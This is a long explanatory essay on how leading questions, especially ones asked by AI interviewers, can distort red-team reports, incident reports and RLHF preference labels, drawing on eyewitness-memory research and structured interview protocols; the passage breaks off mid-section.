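# How questions posed by AI systems can distort human testimony and feedback

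## What human feedback is and how a question can distort it

Human feedback is information people give developers about an AI system, such as what it did, how well it did it, and which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use it to find faults before a release and to train later versions. They collect much of it through forms, rating buttons and human interviewers, but AI systems now ask some of the questions. Psychologists who study witnesses have long known that how an interviewer asks a question can change a witness's answer, and sometimes their memory of the event. Whether the same happens when an AI system asks the question is less settled.

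Suppose a company pays an outsider to red-team a new chatbot, which means trying to make it fail and reporting what happened. An AI system then interviews the tester and asks, "How serious was the leak of personal data?" The tester hasn't said that any data leaked. The tester saw the chatbot print a name and a street address, which might belong to a real person or might be made up. Some testers would object to the question, but it's easier to pick a level of seriousness. Once the tester says "moderate", the company's records will show a moderate leak of personal data that nobody reported.

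Contamination is a change in an answer that comes from the questioning and not from what the person saw or prefers. A person's suggestibility is how far their answers shift towards what a question or questioner implies.

### Open, closed and leading questions

The interviewer could have started with "Tell me what happened." This is an open prompt, which asks for an account in the person's own words. A closed question allows only yes, no or one of a few options, as in "Did the chatbot reveal anyone's personal data?" A leading question presupposes a fact or hints at the expected answer. A closed question may lead only slightly or not at all, and it is easy to answer "no" to the one about personal data. "Tell me about the leak" is phrased as an open prompt, but it leads as much as "How serious was the leak?" because both presuppose a leak.

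Police guidance favours open questions because they bring more detailed and accurate answers than yes/no or forced-choice questions and leave less room for the interviewer's own expectations, as *A critical analysis of gender-based violence reporting and evidence building applications (GBVxTech)* explains. Yet human interviewers in child abuse cases still tend to ask closed, leading and repeated questions, according to *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation*, a study of simulated interviews.

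The developers of one AI interviewer work with a wider definition. In *SparkMe* (2026), a question leads if it introduces new content, embeds a presupposition or evaluates what the person just said. That takes in confirmatory feedback, a reply which tells the person that an answer was right. It also takes in a lot of ordinary conversation. In a sample chat from Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, someone says they began thinking about the green transition at about 20, and the follow-up asks which "specific event or experience" at that age set them off. Perhaps there was no event, and the interest just grew. Plenty of interviewers would let that question pass all the same, and it's far milder than asking about a leak. (The sample shows an interface that human and AI interviewers shared, so it says nothing about which of them is likelier to ask such things.)

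### What developers collect, and what "accurate" means

The tester's account is a report of what happened. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what OpenAI commonly wants from outside testers: the prompts they typed and the outputs they got, a category for the finding, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how they chose that level. These testers supply the finding and then rate it, whereas the AI interviewer in the example supplied the finding itself and asked only for the rating.

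Incident reports are answers of the same kind from a wider public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A flaw is broader, and covers conditions or behaviour that would allow a violation. So a tester who files the stray address as an incident is claiming that harm, loss or a violation has already occurred. The paper's own form opens with classification questions, which is practical because the later fields depend on them, but it means people must label a problem before they describe it.

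A report is accurate if it matches what happened, and often somebody can check it against a record that covers the same thing. The chat log will show whether the address appeared, but not whether anyone lives there. Reports about things outside the log are harder to check. The AI company Anthropic (2025) had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, and 65% of the general sample described AI's main role in their work as augmentative, meaning that they worked with it rather than simply handing tasks over. In the company's data on Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks fit that description. The interviewees may have misreported, but the figures are hard to compare because one counts people and the other counts tasks, the two samples may differ, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

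Some feedback is a judgement, such as whether a summary is correct or how good a reply is on a scale from 1 to 5. A judgement about a fact is accurate if it agrees with the fact. A judgement about quality is accurate if it applies the stated standard, but people can hold different standards without noticing. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator (a person paid to label or compare texts or AI outputs) might read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as actionable. Written guidelines reduce these differences but don't eliminate them. Guven and colleagues had two people use coding guidelines to score how specific interview answers were on a five-point scale. The two gave the same score only 53% of the time, though they came within one point of each other 94% of the time. With this much variation, if a question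 raised everyone's scores by half a point, the effect would be hard to spot in any single answer.

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt an annotator chose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen reply is often just the better of those shown, and that both may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns against treating preference data like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is false.

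No recording exists of what somebody prefers, so Ghafouri and colleagues look for signs of a settled preference: the person gives the same answer later, the person gives the same answer to an equivalent wording, the answer predicts what they choose, and it fits their related attitudes. These tests seem sensible, but they mostly measure consistency, and an annotator who hears the same leading question twice may well give the same answer twice. Changing the wording is probably the best of the four for exposing a bad question.

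### Three routes of contamination

The memory of the tester who said "moderate" may have changed. In that case, if a neutral colleague asked a week later, the tester would sincerely describe a leak. Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" for the drop in accurate memory that follows exposure to false information about an event.

The tester may also have complied, giving the answer that the questioner seemed to want without believing it. Sepulvado (2026) found something similar in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, which assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked them to elaborate and sorted their open-ended answers into categories during the conversation. The sorting produced slightly too many false positives, which Sepulvado attributes to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes. Acquiescence isn't quite compliance, since someone who agrees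 out of habit may hold no contrary belief, but the two look identical in the data.

Questions can also distort feedback about preferences, because a preference may form while the person is being asked about it. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot that interviews customers about the software they want. With a short set of instructions, it often introduced its own ideas, for instance by asking whether the customer would like extra features "such as appointment reminders, loyalty programs, or feedback collection". A shop owner who had never thought about loyalty programmes might answer yes. It would be odd to call that a false memory, and the owner isn't necessarily being polite either. They may have wanted the feature as soon as they heard of it, in which case the interview worked as intended. Or they may have formed a preference from the only three options they were offered, and would have formed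 a different one if the chatbot had suggested other features.

In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, many interviewees began by talking about productivity. The AI interviewer then asked what hope lay behind that, and a wish to automate e-mail turned into a wish for more time with family. Anthropic thinks the question brought out a deeper wish, and that may well be right. But the question presupposes that there is a deeper wish, and time with family is a respectable answer to come up with. I doubt anyone could tell from a transcript alone whether the question revealed the wish or prompted it.

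The distinction between these routes matters because they call for different remedies. A person who complied still has the true account, and a better interviewer can get it. If the memory has changed, a second interview will produce a sincere but wrong answer, so safeguards have to be in place before the first question. If the preference formed only as the person was being asked, there may be no earlier answer to recover.

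### From preference labels to a reward model

Contaminated preferences matter to developers largely because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's requests. Second, they collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any output. Third, they train the language model further so that its outputs score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first, general stage, but it's the part that depends most directly on what people said they liked.

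The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score rA and output B the score rB, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^-(rA - rB))

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^-1), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the difference matters. Training starts with the recorded choices and fits the scores that make them as probable as possible.

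Suppose that 100 annotators compare A and B, and that with neutral wording they would split 50 to 50, giving a best-fitting difference of 0. Some feature of the question, perhaps a hint that A is the improved version, moves 23 of them from B to A. The split becomes 73 to 27, and the best-fitting difference rises to about 1. The reward model then scores A clearly higher than B, and further training will push the language model towards outputs like A.

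Careless answers do less harm than this. If the annotators really favoured A by 73 to 27, and a fifth of them clicked at random, the difference would shrink from about 1 to about 0.77, but A would stay ahead. A slanted question can create a lead even when annotators have no preference. Adding more annotators won't help if they all get the same question, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

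The reward model can't correct for the question's wording either. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an entry in a preference dataset usually consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, so the question the annotator answered is missing. The strength of the preference tends to be lost too. Lambert notes that some early projects asked for it on an eight-point scale and then reduced it to a plain choice for training. In most of this work, annotators respond to a fixed screen, not an AI interviewer, and Lambert adds that small changes to the screen are not well studied.

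### What may differ when a machine asks

A form gives everyone the same questions, but an AI interviewer can improvise, and developers differ on how much they allow. Some earlier systems wrote their own questions under broad headings. Guven and colleagues limited their system to a fixed set of main questions but let it write follow-ups and rephrase where necessary. They also told both the human and AI interviewers to avoid leading questions. Does such an instruction work, and does the improvised wording introduce presuppositions?

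An AI interviewer can also reply to every answer. In the same experiment, with 41 university students, the AI system asked more than twice as many questions per interview as the human interviewers did. Each extra question gives the interviewer another chance to introduce an assumption or respond more warmly to one answer than to another. But the extra questions can also be open ones, so a higher count doesn't by itself mean more distortion.

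People may also defer to an AI system because it seems to know the answer already. A tester could reasonably think that a system asking about a leak has read the logs and knows there was one. An AI interviewer does sometimes have such knowledge. Anthropic tells its interviewees that Claude may draw on their earlier conversations if they have switched on its memory feature. Still, people might defer less to a machine than to a human interviewer. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, only participants with the AI interviewer ever skipped a question, which could mean that people feel less need to oblige a machine. All participants knew which kind of interviewer they had, and the researchers accept that this alone may have changed their answers.

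When one AI system conducts every interview, its habits can skew all the answers in the same direction, whereas human interviewers have different habits, some of which will cancel out. For the study of 81,000 people, Anthropic had one system interview 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages within a week. The system asked everyone about their hopes before their concerns, and Anthropic grants that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive. Researchers' expectations can also affect every interview. For its earlier 1,250 interviews, Anthropic included its hypotheses about each group in the instructions Claude used to plan the questions. Human researchers reviewed the plan, but Claude was not blind to the answers they expected.

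Finally, an AI interviewer may be asking about itself. Anthropic's interviewer is a version of Claude, the interviewees in the larger study were Claude users, and the company uses their answers to improve its models and services. It planned a further round of interviews on whether Claude makes people's lives better. Someone who thinks it doesn't might soften the answer, as they would with a person, or be blunter because no one's feelings seem to be at stake. To find out, researchers would have to put the same questions to similar people through an interviewer with no connection to Claude and compare the answers.

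## How human interviewers change what witnesses report

Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown people the same filmed event, changed one thing about the questioning and compared the answers. The questions come from human interviewers or printed questionnaires. Because the researchers have the film, they also know which answers are wrong.

### A verb, a barn and a road sign

In the most famous of these experiments, described in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes. After each film, the students wrote an account in their own words and then answered questions. Some were asked "About how fast were the cars going when they smashed into each ..." Others got the same question with "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed". The cars'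 real speed had little effect on the estimates, which averaged 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two staged at 40.

The verb may have tipped unsure students towards a higher guess, or it may have made students remember a worse crash. To find out, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 the "smashed" question and 50 the "hit" question, and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the others. Even among students who had given similar speed estimates, those asked the "smashed" question were more likely to report glass, so they weren't simply deducing it from a high speed. Still, 34 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group correctly said no.

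The speed result has not held up well. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) showed 1,204 people a nine-second clip online and found no reliable difference between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". Participants did understand the verbs differently, taking "smashed" to imply about 60 mph and "contacted" about 20. At least three earlier attempts had also failed to reproduce the result. Those attempts left out the written account that came before the questions in 1974, but the 2024 study included it and still found no reliable effect. If anything, the verb had less influence on people who wrote longer accounts. That might be a small reason to start with an open prompt, though people who wrote more may also have watched more closely.

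Holmes and colleagues didn't replicate the part of the study that asked participants about glass a week later. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan is preparing a replication in about 20 languages. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, he writes that Loftus recalled that the original participants may have heard glass breaking. If they did, answering "yes" was a much more understandable mistake. The sound wouldn't explain why the "smashed" group made that mistake more often, since everyone watched the same film, but a difference of nine people between two groups of 50 is weak evidence for such a famous finding.

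Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested whether a false presupposition in a question changes what witnesses later report. She asked 150 students about the speed of a white sports car they had just seen on video. For half of them, the question included the words "when it passed the barn", though the video had no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this half said they had seen a barn, against 2.7% of the others.

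Mentioning a barn without presupposing it existed might have had the same effect. Loftus tested this with another 150 people, who watched a film that ends with a car hitting a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A third group got neither. A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. On average, people said yes to things that weren't there 29.2% of the time after the presupposing questions, 15.6% after the direct ones and 8.4% after neither. So direct questions also increased false reports, though less than presupposing ones did. A tester who answers "no" to "Did the chatbot reveal anyone's personal data?" may still be slightly more likely to remember a leak a week later.

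False numbers in questions have a similar effect. In another of the films, eight demonstrators disrupted a class. A week after reading a question that mentioned twelve demonstrators, people remembered an average of 8.85, while those whose question mentioned four remembered 6.40. Only a tenth of each group reported the exact number from the question. Loftus also describes interviews about people's own lives, where there is no film to check the answers against. People asked whether they got headaches "frequently" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked whether they got them "occasionally" reported 0.7.

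In all these cases the question added something, but Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested whether a question could override something people had seen. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction and then knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered questions, one of which mentioned either the sign they had seen or the other one. Twenty minutes later they had to choose between two slides, one with each sign. Of the students whose question mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one.

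That gap exaggerates the harm, because the first group's question helped them by mentioning the right sign. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, with 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after a question that mentioned the right sign, 19 after one that mentioned no sign, and 13 after one that mentioned the wrong sign. In a further experiment with 648 students, 46% of those asked about the wrong sign straight after the slides chose correctly, compared with 31.5% of those asked just before a test that was up to a week later. Students in this second group were also more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

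### Where the wrong answer comes from

Suppose a witness sees a hammer in a film, then reads a text that mentions a screwdriver instead, and later reports a screwdriver. The text may have altered the memory of the hammer or made it inaccessible. The witness may also remember both tools but forget which one was in the film, a mistake psychologists call source confusion. Or the witness may never have noticed the hammer, in which case the text filled a gap without altering an existing memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) also note that the witness may remember both tools and trust the text more, or may remember neither and guess.

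The 1978 paper tried to rule out that people were only going along with the experimenter. After the test, the researchers explained the trick and asked people which sign they had really seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had been misled and had chosen wrongly, only two (12%) now answered both questions correctly. But that is a small sample, and someone who had complied a minute earlier might not have wanted to admit it.

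McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) made a more basic objection in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, arguing that the usual test would show a drop in accuracy even if the suggestion had damaged nobody's memory. Suppose 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest don't. Without a suggestion, the rest guess between hammer and screwdriver and half of them are right, so 40% + 30% = 70% choose correctly. Now suppose that, after a suggestion, half of those who don't remember the hammer remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. Only 30% of the whole group is left to guess, so the total correct falls to 40% + 15% = 55%, even though everyone who remembered the hammer still does.

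Their modified test replaced the screwdriver with a tool that nobody had seen or read about, such as a wrench. People who remember only the screwdriver now have to guess, so the score should return to 70% if the misleading information didn't damage their memory of the hammer. McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with slides of a repairman who steals from an office. On the usual test, 72% of the control group and 37% of the misled group chose correctly. On the modified test, the figures were 75% and 72%.

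Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the new test wasn't sensitive enough to show whether the memories had survived. People who have lost the memory still guess right half the time, so if a suggestion erased the memory of the hammer for 10% of people, the score would fall by only 5 points. They cited a student thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the procedure with a more sensitive test that let people spread betting points over four tools. He found a small effect of misinformation even when the suggested tool wasn't one of the four. The effect was much smaller than on the usual test, and Loftus and her colleagues accepted that a good part of the original result came from people who had never stored the detail.

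The reply also argued that memories may blend. In an earlier study by Loftus, people saw a green car drive past an accident and then read that it was blue. Some of them later picked a bluish green from a colour wheel. A test that offers only a hammer or a wrench doesn't allow an answer in between. McCloskey and Zaragoza could say that these people remembered both colours and deliberately chose one in between, and the reply's only real answer is that people defended their blends with great conviction.

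Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the forced choice with separate yes/no questions, so that a person who remembers both tools can accept both. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) pooled 44 experiments that had used the modified test and found that misled people scored about 72% and people who weren't misled about 76%. So being misled probably does damage the original memory somewhat, but far less than a drop from 75% to 41% suggests.

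Source confusion probably accounts for much of the rest. Lindsay (1990), in *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details*, told people before the test that anything they had learned from the misleading narrative was wrong. They still reported details from the narrative when it had come soon after the slides and in the same voice, but mostly left them out when it had come two days later in a different voice. These errors don't look like compliance, or like gap-filling by people who know where the details came from.

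Studies of warnings support the same conclusion. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of this research, reports a pooled analysis in which telling people afterwards about the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half. A warning can't restore a lost memory, so many of the misled people must still have had some memory to rely on. However, results varied widely between studies, from warnings that did nothing to warnings that removed the effect entirely.

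Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar ended by suggesting that the question of what happens to the original memory may be unanswerable, and that what people honestly report matters more. That's reasonable up to a point for a court, but an interviewer would still want to know whether the original memory survives, because a witness who has only confused two sources may be able to sort them out.

### Repetition, praise and pressure

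The misinformation described so far came mostly on paper, but a live interviewer can also repeat it. The 2025 review describes an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a film of a burglary and a police chase, then were given false details either once or three times during questioning. Repetition misled people more, especially when the repetitions came in different forms, perhaps because a detail that people have both heard and read seems to have independent support.

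The effect of repeating a question depends on the question's form. Poole and White (1991) asked children and adults the same questions several times about a scene they had witnessed. Repeating open questions did little harm, but repeating yes/no questions led four-year-olds to change their answers, quite possibly because they took the repetition to mean that their first answer was wrong.

An interviewer's reaction to an answer can also change what a witness remembers. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, showed people a film clip and then made them answer questions about things that hadn't happened in it, such as where a character was bleeding after a fall. People had to answer even if they protested that they were guessing. The interviewer responded neutrally to some of the answers they made up and told them that others were correct. A week later, people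 were more likely to falsely remember the details that the interviewer had confirmed, and were more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to bring up those details unprompted.

Praise can also change how witnesses describe the quality of their own evidence. Wells and Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to find him in a set of photographs. He was in none of them, so all 352 people who picked someone were wrong. Some were then told, "Good, you identified the actual suspect." They later recalled that they had been more certain at the time, had a better view and decided faster than people who were told nothing. Asking how certain they were before giving the feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it. People who denied that the remark had influenced them had shifted as much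 as those who admitted it, so there is little point in asking witnesses whether an interviewer swayed them.

The most heavily pressured interviews in this literature come from the McMartin preschool case in California. In 1983 a mother accused a worker at the preschool of abusing her son. Interviewers then questioned hundreds of children, many of whom described abuse, sometimes in bizarre terms. The case ended in 1990 without a conviction. In *More Than Suggestion*, Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998) identified techniques the interviewers had used besides leading questions. The interviewers told children what others had supposedly said, praised them for allegations, showed disappointment at denials, repeated questions they had already answered and invited them to speculate.

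To test these techniques, the researchers had a young man visit a preschool, read a story and hand out treats. A week later they questioned 66 children about things he hadn't done. The children agreed to about 17% of the false accusations when asked leading questions alone. When the researchers added the McMartin techniques, the children agreed to 58% after only a few minutes of questioning.

Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000), in *Allegations of Wrongdoing*, tested two suggestive interviewing techniques separately with 120 children aged five to seven. Praising "yes" and mildly disapproving of "no" raised false allegations against a visitor from 12% to 35%, and raised fantastic claims, such as a helicopter ride away from school, from 5% to 52%. Hearing what other children had said made little difference. The children kept to their stories in a second interview without the praise. They may have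 believed those stories, or they may have seen no easy way to take an accusation back.

Adults can discount a questioner they have reason to distrust. When Dodd and Bradshaw (1980) attributed misleading questions about a car accident to a lawyer for one of the drivers, the questions' usual effect on memory largely disappeared. In most experiments, people have no such reason for distrust. The questionnaire comes from a scientist who has presumably seen the film, so they reasonably believe it and are misled.

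### Scoring a person's suggestibility

The experiments above compare groups, but courts often want to know how suggestible one person is. Many experts measure this with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1984. The person hears a short story about a robbery and recalls as much of it as possible, usually once straight away and again after about 50 minutes. The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. The Yield score, from 0 to 15, is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with.

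Next, however accurate the answers were, the examiner firmly tells the person that they have made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate, then asks all 20 questions again. Each clear change of answer adds a point to the Shift score, which runs from 0 to 20. The total score is Shift plus the number of misleading questions the person went along with the first time. Someone who goes along with nine misleading questions and changes one answer under criticism therefore gets the same total, 10, as someone who goes along with one and changes nine. But the first person needs an interviewer who doesn't lead, while the second needs one who doesn't show displeasure. Shift also counts changes in either direction, so correcting a wrong answer adds the same point as abandoning a right one.

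Neither score shows whether the person believed what they said. Gudjonsson later published a separate questionnaire for compliance, in which people report how readily they go along with others in daily life.

In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues doubt that the scale predicts how someone behaves in a police station. Accepting misinformation in one kind of task is a poor predictor of accepting it in another. For example, people who misremembered a can of Coke as a Pepsi after a suggestion were not especially prone to false memories of word lists or things they had only imagined. Young children, older adults and people with lower scores on intelligence tests tend to be more suggestible, but even people who can recall almost every day of their lives accept misinformation about as often as anyone else. The scale may still be useful for spotting extreme cases, but an ordinary score is much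 weaker evidence that a person would have resisted a particular interviewer.

### The case for the first test

*Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, 2018) argues that a confident witness is usually right, and an unsure one much more likely to be wrong, if investigators test memory early, properly and before anyone has contaminated it. Careless handling can contaminate a DNA sample without making DNA evidence unreliable in general, and the paper argues that the same is true of memory.

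According to Wixted and Wells (2017), a properly run line-up has only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and the witness is told that the culprit may be absent. The officer in charge should not know which person is the suspect and should record the witness's confidence at once. Without that record, a court can miss the witness's initial doubts. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett read the trial transcripts of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had misidentified and whom DNA later cleared. In 57% of the cases, the witness mentioned having been uncertain at the first identification, but the uncertainty had usually gone by the time of the trial.

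The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Loftus and Garrett wrote *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021) with Wixted and Wells. The paper argues that the first test itself contaminates the witness's memory. After a witness sees the suspect's photograph, the face will be familiar the next time, whether or not the suspect was at the crime. Nothing can undo this, so later identifications deserve little weight.

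Researchers still dispute how much a confident first answer should count in a real case. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with Confidence?*, warn against relying on it too heavily. Some confident witnesses are wrong even under good conditions, and police often don't meet those conditions. The timing of the first test also matters. Witnesses to the same crime tend to talk to each other, so a statement given to police an hour later may already include what somebody else saw. Wixted's claim applies to uncontaminated memories, and seems well supported for those. But the claim doesn't establish how many memories are still uncontaminated when an interviewer arrives, and that number must vary a lot between kinds of events.

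A related dispute is about memories of whole events that never took place. In the "lost in the mall" study, researchers and relatives persuaded about a quarter of participants, over several interviews, that they remembered some or all of an invented childhood episode. The rate was around 30% in an analysis that combined eight such studies. Andrews and Brewin (2024) recoded the reports from an Irish repeat of the mall study and found that many of them might consist of real memories. According to the 2025 review, defenders reply that false memories usually contain real pieces. That is fair, but someone who really got lost in a different shop has made a smaller mistake than someone who never got lost. Either way, producing such reports takes repeated interviews and a trusted relative's word, which is much more than one badly worded question.

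### From the film to the street

A film gives researchers a record of what happened, and random assignment lets them attribute any difference in the answers to the question. But most of the details tested this way are minor. The students in the road sign study saw each slide for about three seconds. When Loftus, Miller and Burns asked other students to fill in a diagram of the scene, only 45% put in the correct sign, and by two days after the slides, people who had received no hint were choosing at chance level. Suggestion can easily change what people report about a detail they remember so poorly, and the answers in the study had no consequences.

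Witnesses to a real event can be much harder to mislead. Yuille and Cutshall (1986), in *A Case Study of Eyewitness Memory of a Crime*, interviewed 13 of the 21 people whom police had questioned about a fatal shooting outside a Canadian gun shop. Four to five months after the shooting, their accounts were still detailed and mostly accurate, and two misleading questions had almost no effect. However, the 13 were volunteers and had already described the event to police, which may have strengthened their memory of it.

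Stress alone doesn't seem to protect people from suggestion. In a study of military training that the 2025 review describes, personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation, and some later received false information about it. Despite the stress and their training, they were open to suggestions about who the interrogator was and about details such as whether the room had contained a weapon or a telephone. The interrogation was closer to a crime than a film is, and the researchers still knew what had happened.

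In most criminal cases, nobody knows for certain what happened, so a witness's answers can't be checked against the facts. The McMartin transcripts show what the interviewers said and when the children's answers changed, but there is no film of the preschool to show whether a given answer was true. Garven and colleagues showed that the interviewers' techniques produce false accusations, but only of acts mild enough to test with children, such as tearing a book or throwing a crayon. No ethical experiment could test whether the techniques also produce false accusations of abuse. The McMartin interviews were studied because the case was notorious, so they don't show how often other interviewers use the same techniques.

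## Structured interview protocols and the tests of them

By the early 1980s, psychologists knew much more about how interviewers spoil a witness's account than about how to get a good one. Police had even less guidance. *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* (Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues, 1986) cites a 1975 survey in which more than half of the police departments polled gave new investigators no formal training. Researchers have since written protocols that guide an interviewer step by step. Two of the best known are the Cognitive Interview, mainly for adults, and the NICHD protocol, for children.

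### The Cognitive Interview

The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher based the Cognitive Interview on two ideas about memory. The first is that a memory has many elements, and a cue works better when it shares more of them. The second is that several routes may lead to the same memory, so a detail that one cue doesn't bring back may come back with another. The interviewer explains four methods before the witness starts talking and leaves a list of them in view.

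First, the witness restores the context. They picture the room, the furniture, the light, the weather, any smells and anyone nearby, and think about how they felt. Suppose a woman saw a robbery while queuing in a shop. She may not remember what the robber wore when an officer asks, but recalling the cold air from the open door might remind her that he had gloves on. She supplied that cue herself, so the officer hasn't mentioned gloves or anything else that she could mistake for a memory.

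Second, she reports everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial. Witnesses often don't know what matters to an investigation, and one trivial detail may lead to an important one.

Third, she goes through the events in a different order, perhaps backwards or starting from whatever struck her most. People who tell a story forwards may skip details that don't fit how robberies usually go.

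Fourth, she changes perspective. She recalls the scene from other positions she was in, or takes the role of someone else who was there and thinks about "what he or she must have seen". This looks like the weakest of the four methods, because if she describes the gun as the cashier must have seen it, nobody can tell how much she remembers and how much she infers. Inviting witnesses to speculate was also one of the techniques that did harm in the McMartin interviews.

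Once the witness has finished, the interviewer can help with gaps. For a forgotten name, the witness goes through the alphabet looking for the first letter. For a number, they think about whether it was high or low and how many digits it had. These prompts are narrow, but none contains a possible answer, unlike "Was his name John?"

### More details, and more wrong ones

To test the Cognitive Interview, Geiselman and colleagues showed 89 students police training films of violent crimes. Two days later, 17 experienced interviewers, including detectives and CIA investigators, questioned the students one at a time. Some used the Cognitive Interview, some used hypnosis, and the rest used their normal methods. All had to begin by asking for an account in the student's own words, so the experiment tested what the Cognitive Interview's four techniques add to an open prompt.

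Students recalled an average of 41.2 correct details in the Cognitive Interview and 29.4 in the standard one, although the cognitive interviewers asked fewer questions (about 55 against 69). Hypnosis did about as well, but inducing it took 27 minutes, while explaining the Cognitive Interview's four methods took less than 7. Several American states also restricted evidence from hypnosis, partly for fear that it makes people more suggestible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 51 people who weren't students, the Cognitive Interview's advantage shrank to about 6 details, or 17%.

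A further experiment tested two of the methods separately. Students who wrote down what they remembered of a filmed bank robbery averaged 17.7 correct details. Those who also restored the context averaged 23.3, and those who used all four methods averaged 27.7. The instruction to report everything also helped on its own. The researchers didn't test the other two methods separately, because they had seen witnesses produce details with them in the recorded interviews. Those interviews are weaker evidence, since a witness who retells a story may well add something whatever the order or perspective.

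Geiselman and colleagues concluded that the extra details came without extra errors. In their first experiment, people gave an average of 7.3 wrong details in the Cognitive Interview and 6.1 in the standard one, but there were too few people to establish a difference that small. *The cognitive interview* (1999), a meta-analysis by Köhnken and colleagues of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that errors do rise. Correct details increased by 0.87 standard deviations, which would mean that the average person in a Cognitive Interview gives more correct details than about 81% of people in standard interviews. Wrong details increased by 0.28 standard deviations, which would mean that the average person gives more wrong details than about 61%.

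The proportion of correct details hardly changed, at 85% in the Cognitive Interview and 82% in the standard one. A detective looking for leads will probably welcome the extra material, because other evidence can rule out the mistakes. A court that relies on a single detail is no better off, since roughly one detail in six or seven is wrong after either kind of interview. Köhnken and colleagues also found that a later "enhanced" version of the Cognitive Interview produced more errors than the original. But the gain in correct details was larger for staged events than for films, and larger when people had taken part in the event, and both conditions are closer to what a real witness experiences.

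Geiselman and colleagues tested whether the Cognitive Interview protects people from misleading questions. Two actors interrupted 42 students who were memorising a list of words and took away the projector. Two days later, half the students used the interview's four methods to write their accounts. One question then included a false detail, such as a green backpack when the backpack was blue. When the researchers later asked about the detail directly, 49% of the Cognitive Interview group gave the false answer, against 60% of the others. Only 15% of the Cognitive Interview group and 5% of the others gave the right one.

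With about 21 students in each group, gaps of that size amount to about two people. More students in the Cognitive Interview group did remark, unprompted, that the experimenter had tried to mislead them (30% against 5%), so the methods may have helped some of them notice the trick. But about half of the group still accepted the false detail, which suggests that searching memory carefully is a poor substitute for avoiding misleading questions.

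### The NICHD protocol for children

Children who may have suffered abuse are often the only witnesses, so an interviewer has to give them every chance to describe any abuse without suggesting it to them. The NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, has the strongest research base of the protocols for such interviews, according to *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody and child maltreatment*. The current script is the *Revised Investigative Interview* (2021), from the International Society for the Prevention of Child Abuse and Neglect (ISPCAN).

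The revised protocol starts with rapport-building, whereas the original put the ground rules first. The interviewer asks what the child likes to do, then about something fun and something unpleasant that has happened to them, and avoids asking about the place where the suspected abuse happened. The original protocol suited children who were already willing to talk, as *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol* explains, and its developers revised it to help reluctant ones.

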